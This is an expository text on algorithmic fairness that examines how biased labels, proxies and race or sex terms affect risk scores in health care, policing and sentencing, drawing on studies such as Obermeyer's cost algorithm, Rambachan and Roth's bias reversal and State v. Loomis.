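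Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. So Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race.

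The algorithm predicted next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests that poverty makes care harder to reach and that some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

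The cost data were therefore accurate as a record of spending. The error was to treat spending as a record of need, which was wrong because access to care was unequal. As a result, the algorithm was biased against Black people when used to find the sickest patients, even though it was calibrated for predicting costs.

The paper's abstract reports that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. No working algorithm could do this, because the swaps relied on knowing which conditions patients would turn out to have. To see what changing the prediction target would achieve in practice, the researchers trained new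 models on the same kind of data.

| What the new model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm's target from health costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked highest. This change sacrificed little unless the programme's purpose was to find expensive patients. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could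 override the score, but they reduced the disparity much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores.

This correction gave nobody a bonus for being Black. The case also shows that a simple comparison of selection rates can mislead. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so an auditor who wanted equal selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm already favoured them, and would have corrected it in the wrong direction.

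The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so it may miss illness in people with poor access to care. If so, the true disparity was probably larger than the study found. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

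### Other evidence from outside the data

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, agree that an association between a protected characteristic and an outcome doesn't show what caused it. They suggest that a strong correlation between predicted costs and an established measure of need, such as chronic conditions, would support using costs. The health study shows that a strong overall correlation isn't enough. Its cost and need measures were highly correlated, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score.

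Where no second measure exists, auditors can check how the records were made. The university could draw a random sample of students with no recorded degree and trace them. A bank's fraud analysts usually inspect only the transactions that their rules flag, so any fraud the rules miss is recorded as legitimate. Inspecting some transactions at random would show how much fraud the rules miss. Auditors can also examine the measuring instrument, as researchers did when they found that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African American candidates.

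Experiments can test the people who make the records. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for the names, which are associated with different ethnic groups. If the recommendations differ, the name probably caused the difference. Matching recommendations are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because a name is only a small part of what ethnicity involves, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

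Researchers also study past decisions. For example, there is evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than White Americans for the same crime, which makes arrests a poor measure of who reoffends. But knowing that past decisions were biased against a group isn't enough to predict which way an algorithm trained on them will err.

### How biased decisions can produce a kinder algorithm

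Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that an algorithm trained on prejudiced decisions will, in some settings, reverse the prejudice. The common phrase in their title implies that the algorithm will repeat it. In their main example, police officers search pedestrians for contraband, and a data scientist uses the results to predict who is carrying it.

An officer sees things that the files record, such as age and location, and things they omit, such as how nervous the person looks. The officer searches when the chance of finding contraband is high enough to justify the effort. A prejudiced officer acts as if searching a Black person brought an extra benefit, and so searches Black people on weaker evidence. In symbols, the officer searches if

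P(carrying | everything the officer sees) ≥ c − τR,

where c is the cost of a search, R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for White ones, and τ is the strength of the prejudice.

Suppose that, among people with the same recorded features, a third look calm, a third uneasy and a third alarming, and that their chances of carrying contraband are 10%, 30% and 50% respectively. The true average is 30% for both Black and White people. Officers search White pedestrians only if the chance is at least 40%, so they search only the alarming ones and find contraband on half of them. The records for Black pedestrians depend on how prejudiced the officers are.

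| Chance at which officers search Black pedestrians | Share searched | Contraband found, as a share of those searched | Contraband found, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no prejudice) | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 10% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

An algorithm trained on the people whom officers searched will estimate a 50% chance of finding something on White pedestrians, however prejudiced the officers are. For Black pedestrians, its estimate falls from 50% to 30% as the officers become more prejudiced, because they search more Black people who look harmless and find nothing. If the police then let the algorithm decide whom to search, the version trained on the most prejudiced officers' searches will select the fewest Black people. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

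It depends on three conditions:

- *Selective labels*: the files contain an outcome only for people whom the decision-maker selected.
- *Taste-based discrimination*: the decision-maker applies a different threshold to one group, as if selecting its members brought an extra benefit or cost.
- *Unobservables*: the decision-maker uses relevant information that the files omit.

The model also assumes that the outcome is recorded correctly. If officers plant evidence on Black suspects or ignore evidence they find on White suspects, the result may not hold.

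The choice of target matters just as much. If the data scientist trains the algorithm to predict whom officers will search, its estimate for Black pedestrians rises with prejudice, from 33% to 100% in the example. The estimate also rises, but less, if the data scientist counts everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing (last column). In both cases, the algorithm inherits the officers' bias. Hiring programs can inherit bias in the same way, because developers often train them to predict past hiring decisions instead of how well people did the job.

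Rambachan and Roth tested the model on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the information missing from the files, and created artificial data sets by deleting searches to make the officers look more or less prejudiced. As the simulated prejudice grew, the algorithm placed fewer Black people in the riskier half when it predicted contraband, and more when it predicted searches. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data, but not that the real officers behaved as the model assumes.

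An algorithm can also reverse a manager's prejudice when that prejudice keeps people out of the records. A manager who demands more of Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, including in qualities the files don't record, and an algorithm trained on employees' performance will then overrate Black applicants in general. Someone who knew only that the manager was prejudiced might add a bonus for Black applicants, which would increase an error that already favoured them. Conversely, the model implies that if a manager has hired a group by a lower standard to correct for bias, its employees will perform less well on average than others with the same recorded features, and the algorithm will underrate later applicants from that group.

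Selective records also limit what researchers can learn about accuracy. If officers search a third of a group and find contraband on half of the people they search, the share of the whole group carrying contraband could be anywhere from 17%, if nobody else has any, to 83%, if everybody else does. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what researchers can still conclude from such data about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

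### Two assumptions about what the data hide

Without outside evidence, designers have to make assumptions. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the *construct space*) from the measurements available (the *observed space*). For example, a university may want to admit determined students but can observe only their answers to a questionnaire about determination. They argue that most methods for making algorithms fair implicitly rely on one of two assumptions about how these spaces relate.

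*What you see is what you get* means that the measurements show people nearly as they are. More exactly, the difference between any two people in the data is within a small margin of the real difference between them. This licenses treating people alike when their data are alike, and it makes equalizing results between groups unfair. (Even under this assumption, a yes-or-no decision will separate some people who are nearly identical.)

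*We're all equal* is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, whatever the data show. The assumption justifies giving each group similar results. If it is true, treating people according to their data passes on any distortion in the measurements.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect these assumptions to the usual measures of fairness. They ask when a model produces a larger gap between groups than the real one. Demographic parity prevents this without ruling out a perfect model if the groups are equal underneath, and equalized odds does the same if the data are accurate. Using the wrong measure can limit a model's accuracy. For example, if the university's 60% and 30% are real, no model that satisfies demographic parity can be right about more than 85% of applicants, averaged over the two groups.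 *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) similarly argues that the supposed conflict between individual and group fairness is a disagreement about which assumption holds.

"We're all equal" can be a factual claim that the groups don't differ, or a decision to treat them as if they didn't, on the ground that people should not lose out because of, say, the quality of their neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one because the mathematics is the same, but anyone judging a correction needs to keep them separate. The factual claim, which evidence can refute, supports a correction as a way to restore accuracy. The decision supports redistribution instead, and no audit of the records could show that it was mistaken.

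Whether data misrecord people also depends on which quality the data are meant to measure. Test scores may be accurate for a university that wants applicants who are well prepared now, but badly distorted for one that wants those who had the most potential at birth, because the scores also reflect what has happened to applicants since.

In the health case, both assumptions would have been false. Costs did not accurately reflect patients' health, and the groups were not equal, since Black patients were actually sicker. Equalizing the groups would have hidden the difference in health that the programme needed to account for.

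### When both causes operate

Measurement error and real inequality often occur together, because a group that institutions treat badly may both do worse and have worse records. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B finish the degree, but a quarter of B's degrees are never recorded, so the files show 60% and 30%. Selecting equal shares of each group would ignore the real gap of 20 points, while relying on the files would exaggerate it to 30. Friedler and colleagues recognise this mixed case, and in their terms both policies discriminate, in opposite directions.

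Yeom and Tschantz propose measuring this with α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. It is 0 if the groups are equal and 1 if the whole recorded gap is real. In the university's case, the real gap is 20 points and the recorded gap is 30, so α is two thirds. A model passes their test if the gap between the groups in its results is no more than α times the recorded gap. Setting α too low reduces accuracy. If the university set it to 0, a passing model's average accuracy could not exceed 90%. If the university set it to 1, a model could pass while exaggerating the real gap by ten points.

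They suggest finding α through "social research and public dialogue". Research is the right way to find how much of a gap is real, but dialogue can only help people decide how much of that real gap a decision should reflect. Combining the two answers in a single number would hide which part of a correction is factual. The scale also can't represent cases in which the data understate a gap. In the health study, for example, Black patients cost 12% more than White patients on average but had 58% more active chronic conditions.

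Weerts and colleagues warn that methods that only equalize selection rates are likely to overcorrect in mixed cases, because they treat the whole difference as measurement error. These methods also don't identify whose records are wrong. Weerts and colleagues would rather choose a better target, collect different data, or model the error explicitly.

### Estimating how often the labels are wrong

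Modelling the error requires an estimate of its size. If an audit shows how often the records are wrong, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

true share = (recorded share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real cases that the records show as cases, and f is the share of non-cases that they wrongly show as cases. If the university traces a random sample and finds that the files contain 75% of B's degrees and no false ones, B's true share is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. Missing paperwork then accounts for 10 points of the recorded gap, and the other 20 are real.

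The formula gives an exact answer only if the error rates are exact. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns language models that label posts for content moderators, warns against estimating these rates from whatever examples are easiest to get. If the university traced only graduates who had kept in touch, for example, it might find that the files contained 90% of their degrees. It would then estimate the true share at 33% and miss most of the error.

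Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, try to detect errors without any outside check. They measure how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't, and compare the results between groups. Wrong labels should make the ranking worse in the group they affect. When the researchers changed labels on purpose, the gap between groups grew in nearly all their data sets, though barely in the one based on COMPAS scores. But a group may also be harder to rank because its outcomes depend more on chance, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish faulty data from accurate data about groups that differ. They recommend looking for several possible targets and comparing them.

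Wrong labels do more harm when the model can tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers marked a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy and trained models on the images. Where the images revealed little about group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. Where group membership was easy to detect, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. Ceccon and colleagues found the same pattern in data about income and crime. When only a fifth of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes were mislabelled, its members did better in most of the data sets if the researchers left the group out of the training data. So collecting more data about a neglected group, a common remedy for bias, can hurt its members if nobody checks the labels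 first.

Even a good estimate of the error rate describes only the group. Of every 100 students from B, 70 have no recorded degree. Ten of those 70 did finish, but the formula can't identify which ten. A correction based on the estimate raises the score of every applicant from B, including those who resemble students whose records were correct.

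## Deciding whether a group difference carries information worth keeping

A correction that raises every score in group B treats group membership as evidence about each member, as does any algorithm that uses sex or race to improve a prediction. Danks and London describe a hard case of this kind near the end of *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. Sex is normally irrelevant to how well someone does a job, so a hiring program that uses it has a moral bias. Suppose, however, that sex is correlated with some trait T that predicts performance. An employer could use T without moral objection, but T is hard to measure. Danks and London leave open whether the program may use sex in place of T.

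Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have trait T, and an employer hires only women. The employer will hire more people with T than by choosing at random, but 40% of the women hired will lack T, and 40% of the men turned away will have it. Testing each applicant accurately for T would prevent both errors. In practice, "hard to measure" often means that such a test would cost more than the employer wants to spend. Using sex instead saves the employer money but harms the applicants it misjudges.

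Ignoring sex or race also produces errors, and sometimes they fall on the people whom the omission was supposed to protect.

### Sex in reoffending scores

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares men and women in Broward County, Florida, who had the same COMPAS score for the risk of reoffending. Among those who scored seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores.

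To show why this matters, they work out when a judge should detain someone before trial. If detention has a cost and preventing a crime has a benefit, detention is worthwhile when

risk of a crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, detention is justified only when the person's risk is above 50%. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or more will detain women whose risk is below that threshold. Taking sex into account would let the judge detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety.

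The PCRA, a federal tool that leaves sex out, has the same problem. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp. Among people whom the tool rated a "moderate" risk, the chance of reoffending was 37% for women and 52% for men. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Lenient policing of women could explain part of the gap in arrests for any crime. It is less likely to explain the gap for violent crime, because researchers generally consider those arrests a more reliable record of offending.

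Most offenders are men, so a sex-blind score is close to men's actual risk but well above women's. If women made up 15% of the moderate group, for example, its overall reoffending rate would be about 50%, which overstates the women's risk by 13 points and understates the men's by 2.

For race, however, a separate study by Skeem and Lowenkamp of more than 34,000 offenders found that a given PCRA score meant roughly the same chance of another arrest for Black and White people. This doesn't show that the tool is fair, because arrests may be a racially biased measure of reoffending. Sex can still add information to a score when race adds none, and according to the 2016 study, treating sex and race alike and avoiding both "can be costly".

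Sex may be a proxy for something else here, as in the puzzle. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a police force that recognises, in its policy on risk scores, that gender-based violence drives offending by women more than by men. A model trained on men and women together may score women's risk inaccurately if its data don't record coercion. T would then be a history of abuse, which is difficult to ask about and which many people would not disclose to the police.

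### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016, text on FindLaw), a man whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores argued that any use of sex in calculating them violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a tool that doesn't distinguish men from women will misclassify both, and that using sex "promotes accuracy", which benefits defendants as well as the justice system.

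The defendants who benefit are mostly women. As a man, Loomis had nothing to gain from a more accurate estimate of the risk men pose. He relied on *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Officials had defended the law with statistics, which the US Supreme Court dismissed as "loose-fitting generalities" about groups. But *Craig* was about equal protection, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court didn't decide whether the principle applied to risk scores.

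The court also found Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. So the decision supports using sex less strongly than its language about accuracy suggests.

How COMPAS works is a commercial secret, and the two sides disagreed about how it used sex. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor. The State said everyone answered the same questions and the tool then compared each person with others of the same sex. These methods can have opposite effects. If a score of seven means "riskier than most people of your own sex", a woman with a seven may be much less dangerous than a man with a seven, which is the error that accounting for sex was supposed to remove. A court that approves the use of sex because it improves accuracy therefore needs to know how the tool uses it.

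The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a warning to judges that the scores identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual".

### Race in disease scores

Medicine offers stronger examples of harm from leaving out a protected characteristic, because people whose risk is predicted less accurately can also miss out on care. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) modeled diabetes risk using national health survey data on 18,000 people. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index but not race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients.

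For a hypothetical slim, 30-year-old Asian patient, the race-blind model estimates a 1.15% risk of diabetes, which is below the cut-off for screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have the disease. Across the whole sample, the model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

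A later paper with two of the same authors, *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues), qualifies this. It examines how much patients gain when a model includes race, as well as how much more accurate the model becomes. For heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, race-blind estimates were often badly wrong for some groups, yet at least 95% of people would have received the same medical decision with or without race in the model.

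The few patients whose decisions changed had little at stake, because doctors set the cut-off at the level of risk where the benefits of acting equal the drawbacks. Screening 1,000 patients like the slim 30-year-old would find about 20 cases of diabetes. A cut-off of 1.5% implies that the drawbacks of screening 1,000 people cancel out the benefit of finding 15 cases, so the net gain is worth 5 cases, not 20. For heart disease, the race-blind model already provided a benefit worth 388 cases per 10,000 people, and including race added 2.

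This result changes when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could get statins, many of those refused would have a risk well above the level at which treatment is worthwhile. Including race would then add a benefit worth about 80 cases per 10,000 for Black patients. So race matters much more when treatment is rationed, which is also when giving it to one patient means denying it to another.

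Both figures depend on assumptions that favour using race. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were correct, and they made the race-blind versions by averaging over race instead of fitting new models. A newly fitted race-blind model might recover some of the lost accuracy from other variables.

### Mixed results for cancer recurrence

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) report a less clear-cut result than their conclusion suggests. They followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health system after surgery for bowel cancer, and built four models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. One model left out race and ethnicity. Another included them, with an effect that varied by cancer stage. Race had a larger role in the other two models, which did no better, probably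 because the groups were small.

Including race made the estimates for Black patients better calibrated. Without race, the model overstated the risk for low-risk Black patients and understated it for high-risk ones. The table shows the results, assuming doctors start closer monitoring at a 5% risk of recurrence. Net benefit is the model's usefulness as a percentage of the most any model could achieve.

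| Group | Recurrences missed (without / with race) | False alarms among patients with no recurrence (without / with race) | Net benefit (without / with race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

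The model that included race missed fewer recurrences in every minority group, but it raised more false alarms in those groups and missed more recurrences among White patients. Its net benefit was higher for Hispanic and Asian patients and lower for Black and White patients. Monitoring every Hispanic patient would have served that group better than any of the four models.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. They measured fairness by the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which can shrink because the model gets worse for the best-served group. For example, the model without race ranked patients by risk most accurately among Black patients, and including race narrowed the gap mainly by making that ranking less accurate for them. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the improvement from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts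 to roughly one person.

### A race term that makes up for poor records

A race term can be useful even if the disease works the same way in every group, because the other data may be less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this with family history, which doctors use to decide who needs early screening for bowel cancer. If a clinic never asked about a patient's relatives, or the patient didn't know, the file may show no family history. The lack of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk in a group whose histories are often incomplete.

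The researchers used data on 77,836 people aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, mostly recruited at community health centres. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher proportion of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

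A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. A race-blind model has to use one weight for everyone, which came out as an increase of about 26%. A second model included race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups. Black participants were 69.1% of the sample but only 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk in the race-blind model. With race included, their share of that half rose to 74.4%. The second model was also better calibrated for both groups, but only slightly better at ranking people by risk.

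This supports keeping a race term, but the explanation is less certain than the result. Suppose family history is actually as common among Black participants as among White ones, and the difference of 2.5 points is missing from Black participants' records. Then fewer than 3% of the Black participants with no reported history would actually have one. If the gaps were random, they would reduce the apparent effect of family history only from 74% to about 71%, not eliminate it, so something else must contribute, such as mistaken reports of cancer in the family. Zink and colleagues considered other kinds of misreporting, and the difference between the groups remained when they coded the answers differently and added variables such as income and insurance.

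The cause matters because it determines what would make the race term unnecessary. If the problem is poor records, better interviews would solve it, and would help the individual patient in a way that a group adjustment cannot. Zink and colleagues call for better data. They also warn that a race term can do harm when the outcome is badly recorded, as when an algorithm uses health costs as a proxy for need.

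### Kidneys and the search for a better variable

In the kidney formulas, the race term had the opposite effect on care. It raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, enough to turn an 18 into a 21 and keep a patient above a cut-off of 20. The justification was that Black Americans had higher blood creatinine levels, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, so race served as a proxy for muscle mass.

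That explanation was a conjecture, and later evidence suggests it is incomplete. Yan and colleagues describe a study by Hsu and others in which formulas without race were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for several other things that affect creatinine. So race did carry statistical information, but nobody had identified what underlying factor it reflected.

In July 2020, two American kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider the race term. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the alternatives on accuracy, ease of adoption, effects on care and other criteria. It then recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine formula, accepting its modest bias to stop using race.

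Measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that depends much less on muscle than creatinine does, may make that sacrifice unnecessary. Race had no association with accuracy in formulas based on cystatin C. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that race-free formulas using both substances are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and other patients. Doctors who relied on creatinine and race were therefore using a proxy for something they could have measured better with an additional test.

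### Lungs and the meaning of "normal"

Tests of lung function raise a problem that better measurement can't solve. A doctor measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares it with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, the expected amount also depended on race. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* reports that the adjustment built into American machines is 10% to 15% for Black patients.

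Suppose a Black patient's expected volume is 4 litres before adjustment and 3.5 litres after it, and the patient blows out 3 litres. That is 75% of the unadjusted figure and 86% of the adjusted one. If the lower limit of normal is 80%, the adjustment turns an abnormal result into a normal one.

In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same equations for everyone to interpret lung function tests. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared the old and new equations in 8,431 Black and White people. Changing the equations alone raised the share of Black people with signs of restricted lungs from 26.8% to 37.5% and lowered the share of White people from 22.6% to 18.0%.

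Researchers disagree about whether the new figures are more accurate. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that removing race made its models fit the data worse, and suggests that doctors may now diagnose disease in healthy Black patients and miss it in White ones. By contrast, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites research in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions of illness or complications after surgery. Low lung function also had similar implications for the risk of death regardless of a patient's race.

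Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. Race helps predict how much air a person can blow out, so it is informative when doctors want to know whether a patient's lungs are typical of the patient's group. But it doesn't seem to help predict what will happen to a person who blows out a given amount, so it appears to add little when doctors want to know whether the patient is in danger.

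The first question may also be the wrong one for medicine. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, a paper on American veterans' hospitals, suggests that childhood pollution and poor nutrition are more plausible causes of the difference than inborn traits. If so, the race term counted damage that a group had suffered as normal for that group, and an accurate description of inequality became a reason to give less help to the people inequality had harmed.

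The effects can help or harm the person tested, because an abnormal result can qualify a worker for compensation but disqualify a firefighter. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that the American Medical Association will drop race from the next version of its guides to impairment, which most US states use for workers' compensation. The researchers who proposed the change, writing in 2025, also want a remedy for people whose disability the old equations may have understated. Like the transplant credit, this remedy would have to take account of whom the race term had affected.

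### Deciding whether to keep a group term

Writers who want to keep race or sex in a score and writers who want to remove it often appeal to the same considerations, including who gains. The race terms for diabetes and bowel cancer screening direct more care to groups at higher risk, while those for kidneys and lungs made Black patients look healthier and could delay their care. A person can therefore consistently defend the first pair and reject the second. But asking whether a term favours a disadvantaged group is not enough, because the recurrence model that included race detected more of the cancers in Black patients and still had a lower net benefit for them.

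The decision also depends on whether a better variable exists. Corbett-Davies and Goel show the danger of a coarse variable with the example of a bank that tries to avoid lending to minorities by judging applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If people of all races in a neighbourhood default equally often, the bank's scores will be calibrated, but it will turn away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. A race term can be too coarse in the same way. It makes the same adjustment for a Black patient who grew up beside a motorway and one who grew up in clean air, although pollution is what affects their lungs. *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* adds that racial categories are inadequate proxies for genetic variation, so a race term meant to capture ancestry has the same problem.

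This is a strong reason to look for the underlying cause, but it doesn't justify removing a useful term before anyone has found a replacement, because the possibility of a more precise variable doesn't help a patient with undiagnosed diabetes.

The group difference must also be stable enough to rely on. The court in *Loomis* noted that nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and said that such tools need constant monitoring because populations change. The term in the bowel cancer model is especially likely to become outdated. If clinics began to record family history equally well for everyone, a term fitted to the old records would give that history too little weight for Black patients.

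Finally, using a characteristic can demean people even when it makes a prediction more accurate. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes finishing a careful consultation and then having to answer "Black, White, or other?" before the computer would calculate the risk of heart disease. The doctor had to ask the patient or guess, and welcomes new guidelines that leave race out. Including race in a formula can also suggest to doctors that races differ by nature. This risk is more than theoretical, because early researchers in lung testing used the spirometer to argue that Black people were inferior.

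This harm is hard to weigh against the others. Coots and colleagues mention it as a possible harm of using race, but their calculation includes only the costs and benefits of medical care. Even a small effect on how doctors see their patients might outweigh a benefit worth 2 cases per 10,000. But when treatment is scarce and the benefit is 80 per 10,000, a doctor who leaves race out to avoid giving offence may be sacrificing Black patients' health.

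By these considerations, the employer in Danks and London's puzzle has a poor case for using applicants' sex. The employer gets most of the benefit, a work trial or a better interview could often reveal T directly, and the link between sex and T may weaken as men's and women's lives change. An employer who rejects a man because men tend to lack a trait also tells him that his own abilities don't count. A court that lowers a woman's risk score has a better case, provided that it can't get the information that sex stands in for and that no man serves longer as a result.

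## Choosing a correction and seeing whom it treats differently

An employer who stops using sex as a shortcut may still hire far more men than women. To narrow that gap, a designer can change the prediction target or the data, change how much each record counts in training, constrain the training, or leave the scores alone and move the cut-offs. These methods can all produce the same number of hires from each group while selecting different people. To judge a method, it helps to know where it uses sex or race, and whether two people who differ only in sex or race can get different decisions.

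### An example with 2,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a training programme. A model sorts them into four bands by their chance of finishing, and its estimates are accurate for both sexes.

| Chance of finishing | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 |

If the programme takes everyone with a 0.6 or better chance of finishing, it selects 700 men and 500 women. It takes 500 of the 600 men who would finish, a true positive rate of 83%, and 340 of the 500 women who would finish, a rate of 68%. It takes 50% of the men who would drop out and 32% of the women who would. A woman who would finish is therefore less likely to get in than a man who would, even though the programme applies the same cut-off to everyone and the score is accurate.

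The programme needs 200 more women to select equal numbers without turning away any of the 700 men. Among the remaining women, the highest chance is 0.4, and 300 women have it. The programme selects 200 of them but still refuses all 200 men with the same chance.

### A new target or better data

Before doing that, the programme should check that the scores measure the right thing. Suppose the model predicts who will finish within a year, and many women take longer because they look after children. If the programme only cares whether people finish, it can retrain the model to predict that, and some women will move up a band, as will some men who need longer. Only an auditor uses applicants' sex, to compare the results for men and women, and two applicants with the same file still get the same decision. Researchers used race in the same limited way when they changed the health algorithm's target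 from costs to chronic conditions.

Changing the target still leaves some people worse off, such as healthier patients with high medical bills. A protected characteristic can also influence the choice of target without anyone noticing. A designer who tries 20 targets and keeps whichever selects the most women has chosen it for its effect on women, so a new target needs a justification that doesn't depend on how many people it selects from each group.

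### Reweighting and oversampling

A designer can also make some records count more in training, either by giving them greater weight or by copying them (*oversampling*). Suppose the training data describe 900 men and 100 women. If each woman's record counts nine times, mistakes about women will matter as much in training as mistakes about men. The model gains no new information about women, because nine copies of a record contain the same facts and errors as one. The designer uses sex to set the weights, but if the finished model doesn't use it, applicants whose files differ only by sex get the same score.

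Weights can also change what the data seem to show. Of the 2,000 applicants, 60% of the men and 50% of the women would finish. If past records show the same rates, and the designer counts each woman who finished as 1.5 women, the women's apparent rate rises to 750 out of 1,250, which is also 60%. As with the university's missing degrees, this restores the true rate if the programme lost the records of a third of the women who finished, but redistributes places if the records are complete, and nobody can tell from the code which is the case.

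A model that doesn't use sex as an input can't directly raise every woman's score, so it raises the scores of people whose files resemble women's. Many constraints in training work the same way.

### A fairness constraint in training

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine what they call *disparate learning processes*, which use a protected characteristic in training but leave it out of the finished model. Two applicants with the same file therefore always get the same decision. Some of these methods change the training data. Others add a constraint to training, to find the model with the fewest errors among those that select men and women at nearly the same rate.

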